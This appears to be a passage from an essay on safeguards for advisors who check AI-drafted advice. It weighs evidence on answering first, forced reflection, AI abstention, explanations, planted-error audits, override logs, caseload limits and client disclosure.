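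Physicians scored 75% before they saw any AI output. Those who recorded their own view first ended with 82%, and those who saw the AI output first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

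This result is only weak evidence against the safeguard, because the AI alone scored close to 90% and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its output. Being drawn towards an AI that good raises scores, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects physicians from a wrong suggestion. Because the physicians in the other group recorded their first view, the trial could measure how their answers changed after they consulted the AI. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first group had no earlier answers to compare, so nobody can tell how often the AI made a physician's answer worse.

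Having advisors record their own answer before seeing the AI's is a weak defence by itself. The physicians in the CORA experiment all answered first, yet gave up their right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. The German bankers also rated each loan before seeing the model's rating, and still passed on some of the model's errors. Participants might have abandoned more right answers without that step, but neither study compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first.

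The AI can also anchor on the advisor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's first diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases where the AI went first and 48% where it had already received the physician's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. Such agreement gives false reassurance, so the software should finish its script before it receives the advisor's note.

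The physicians who followed the instructions to answer first took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group. At that rate, an advisor who made four recommendations a year to each of 300 clients would need about 31 extra hours a year. The advisor in the earlier example had 40 minutes of review per client, or 200 hours in all, so answering first would take about 15% of that time. That seems reasonable for a recommendation to invest $300,000, but not for every birthday message.

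### Forced reflection

Writing down a view first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before taking advice. In the classic experiment with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 American online workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation, while others used designs that made them stop and think, for example by delaying the advice.

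| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection cut the share of people who followed its advice from 64% to 48%. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. Forced reflection made no difference to average accuracy over all questions, so a firm that looked only at that average would see no reason to keep it.

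The firm's own staff might not want it either. Participants found the forced designs more complex, and people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where the interventions that most reduced over-reliance often frustrated people. The benefit of the forced designs was also uneven. The share of people who found the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy hard thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance.

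Forced reflection may also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models, cites work in which forced reflection made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop reading them. A firm would therefore do better to interrupt advisors only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and to measure whether the interruptions work on its own advisors.

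### Software that declines to advise

Another approach is for the system to estimate how likely each script is to be wrong and withhold those above a set risk threshold. The advisor then has fewer bad scripts to catch, but has to handle the cases without scripts alone.

Whether withholding low-confidence scripts helps clients depends on how well the advisor handles those cases alone. Suppose software writes 100 scripts, ten of them wrong, and has low confidence in 20, including six of the wrong ones. An advisor who misses two-thirds of errors would pass on four of those six. If the software withholds all 20, clients gain only if the advisor working alone gets fewer than four of those cases wrong, which means being right more than 80% of the time. This assumes that the advisor never spoils a good script. If the advisor often did, the accuracy needed would be lower.

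When an AI sometimes withholds advice, this also affects how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 members of the public made eight personal-finance decisions about topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group every time. For the other group, it answered "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

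Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, 38.2% switched if the AI had never been silent and 53.3% if it sometimes had. Among everyone else, silence seemed to lower the rate slightly, from 73.4% to 68.1%. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. People's actual accuracy, unlike their self-rated skill, did not predict how they responded to silence.

The AI's silence seems to have kept the confident group from ignoring its advice. Before the first silence, confident people in both conditions accepted corrections of their wrong answers at similar rates. Afterwards, they accepted 67% from the sometimes-silent AI and 41% from the one that always advised. They also found the sometimes-silent AI less tiring, but the researchers attribute only about 2 percentage points of the increase in switching to this, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

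Professional advisors probably resemble the confident group, so a firm might reasonably expect fewer, better scripts to hold their attention. The experiment does not show whether they would judge those scripts well, because the AI's advice was always sound and was withheld at random rather than when its confidence was low. If withholding some advice makes advisors more receptive to the rest, they may also be more receptive to the remaining errors, especially if they assume that the software offers advice only when it is right.

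Some evidence from professionals supports withholding doubtful AI advice. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. Letting the AI handle cases on its own would be hard in finance, because even when it is confident, its script can lack a crucial fact, such as when the client needs her money.

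### Explanations and citations

Explanations, which are meant to let the advisor judge the reasoning as well as the answer, have been disappointing. In the CORA experiment, a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer led physicians to abandon right ones. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies. In one, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the other, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

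An explanation of a script probably helps most when the advisor can check it quickly, such as by following a link to the contract page that gives an annuity's maturity date. A note of what the software could not find may be even more useful. "No date on file for when the client needs this money" would prompt the advisor to ask the question missing from the script for the client with $300,000. Adding such notes takes little effort, but somebody has to decide in advance which facts the software should look for.

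### What advisors say about checking

In *AdvisorX*, Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2026) built such notes into a system for academic advisors, who help university students choose courses and meet degree requirements. The system drafts a reply to a student's question from the university's documents and the student's record. The advisor sees the draft with a one-line summary, its sources and a private note of missing information, and can edit it before passing it on. Eight advisors at an American university tried it on four prepared questions and talked through their reactions.

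Five of the eight advisors rated the system useful, and half said that using it had eased their earlier concerns. Several still doubted that it would save work. One said that if a tool was right 99% of the time, "that 1% is going to make it completely useless for me", because someone would have to check every draft to find the wrong ones. Another said that if every reply needed verification, "it didn't help me at all".

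The private notes did not fully work as intended. Some advisors marked drafts as incorrect for using the word "may", even though the note beside the draft explained the uncertainty. When the university's documents held no answer, they preferred the system to decline rather than send a cautious draft that students might misread. The faculty advisors did not know university policy in detail, so Jiang and colleagues could measure only how accurate the drafts seemed to the advisors. A firm could easily make the same mistake by asking a portfolio specialist to approve a script about pension rules.

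The advisors were most willing to let the AI handle a question that the documents answered directly (4.1 out of 5) and least willing when a student might fail a course (2.9). Most considered the draft for that student accurate but wanted to reply themselves, because the student needed a person and might have had a problem that the question did not mention. A client who calls when the market is falling is in much the same position.

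Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the system answer routine questions without review so that advisors can save their attention for the rest. This is sensible when a student asks about a registration deadline. But in finance, the client with $300,000 could ask a routine question about interest rates before making a serious mistake, and an advisor who never saw the question couldn't ask why she wanted to know. The study had eight advisors and no real students, so it is better evidence of how checking feels to advisors than of which questions can safely skip review.

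### Planted errors

A firm can put errors in some scripts to find out whether its advisors are checking them, then tell the advisors what they missed. Airport security uses similar software, which inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Advisors could benefit even more than screeners from the feedback, because they may otherwise wait years to learn whether their advice was good. Planted errors also make mistakes more common, which should help if people stop looking when nearly every draft is fine.

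Experiments with planted errors, including Biro and colleagues' test of faulty drafts, show that the method can measure how well people check for errors. They do not show whether regular tests with feedback improve checking, which remains the main open question about this proposal.

The firm would have to stop each planted error from reaching a client. The software can hold a drafted reply after the advisor approves it, but an advisor may read a live prompt aloud at once, so the firm should test live prompts in rehearsed calls. To test judgment as well as proofreading, the planted errors should include omissions, such as a brief that ignores a client's plan to buy a house, and not only slips such as a misspelt fund name.

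Planted-error tests would give imprecise results for one person. An advisor who caught 13 of 20 planted errors in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Fifty such advisors would face 1,000 errors, enough to estimate the office's rate to within about three percentage points. The tests are therefore better for deciding whether the office's review works than for ranking its staff. The firm should also count how many good scripts advisors reject, because people who expect planted errors may become suspicious of everything. These tests would not show whether the software favours the firm's products; that requires a paired audit.

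### Override logs without penalties

When an advisor rejects a script, the firm should want to know why. If 40 advisors delete the same explanation of a market fall on the same morning, the firm can withdraw it before others use it. Their disagreement would then help colleagues who had missed the error, and clients whose advisors all read the same script.

The usual kind of log can discourage advisors from disagreeing with a script. If accepting a script takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a busy advisor has an incentive to accept. A fairer design would also require a reason for a random sample of acceptances. The firm could also group the entries by script instead of by advisor, and keep override rates out of performance reviews. A target for either more or fewer overrides would be harmful, since advisors can meet it without thinking.

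The case for removing penalties for overrides rests partly on the jury experiments, in which doctors who rejected correct AI advice faced more blame. A firm can promise not to punish an honest override, but it can't promise that a court or regulator will never read the log. The firm also needs to be able to act against careless overrides, which was the concern hospitals raised about California's vetoed bill. A workable rule might protect any override if the advisor gave a reason at the time, even if the reason turned out to be wrong.

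### Limits on caseload

Every safeguard described so far takes time, so it can fail if the advisor has too many clients. A limit could apply to the number of clients or, more directly, to the number of scripts an advisor may approve in an hour. If a proper check takes four minutes and an advisor has an hour a day for checking, the limit is 15 scripts a day. The software could then hold back its lowest-priority suggestions instead of adding them to the queue.

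The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect. Doctors report little time for checking, and the most skilled Alibaba agents gave customers worse service while an assistant drew their attention to other chats. Neither finding shows what the limit should be. Some clients also need far more time than others, so a single cap would be crude. A limit would mainly hurt people who have no advisor, because a firm that limits caseloads must hire more staff, charge more or turn some of them away. The firm could reduce this harm by measuring what share of planted errors advisors catch at different workloads, then setting the limit where that share starts to fall.

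### Telling the client

Clients mostly accept that their advisors use AI, provided that they know about it. *Survey shows that clients don't mind (disclosed) advisor AI use* (Kitces and Henry-Moreland, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 affluent investors by the asset manager Janus Henderson. If their advisor used AI for administrative tasks or educational content, 40% would feel good about it and 12% to 13% would be upset. For investment recommendations, 24% would feel good and 33% would be upset. For automatic replies to texts and emails, 20% would feel good and 40% would be upset. 80% would be upset to learn that their advisor had used AI without telling them.

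These are predictions about feelings, and clients who receive a good email may care less than they expect. Disclosure can still change how people rate the same help. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 nursing education study by Lambert and colleagues, whose title reports that students "Prefer Chatbot Until They Know It Is One". If patients react similarly to drafted replies, a clinic that judges its messages by satisfaction alone will have a reason not to disclose the AI.

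The client still has a good claim to know that AI helped write the script. She can then ask whether the advisor agrees with it, seek a second opinion from someone who uses different software, or ask to speak to a person. But she cannot do the advisor's checking. If the email about her $300,000 ends with "AI helped write this message", she still doesn't know that the brief left out her next house, or that nobody compared the bond funds with a savings account. In the e-book experiment, warnings and labels did little to protect readers, even though they were only choosing a book.

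Labeling a script as AI-generated doesn't change what the advisor knows. An advisor who only skimmed the brief may even feel less need to check it once the client has been warned. A specific disclosure would help more. For example, an advisor can truthfully say "AI drafted this, and I checked that you won't need the money before 2030" only after asking the client. But if the software fills in that sentence too, the client may be told about a check the advisor never made.
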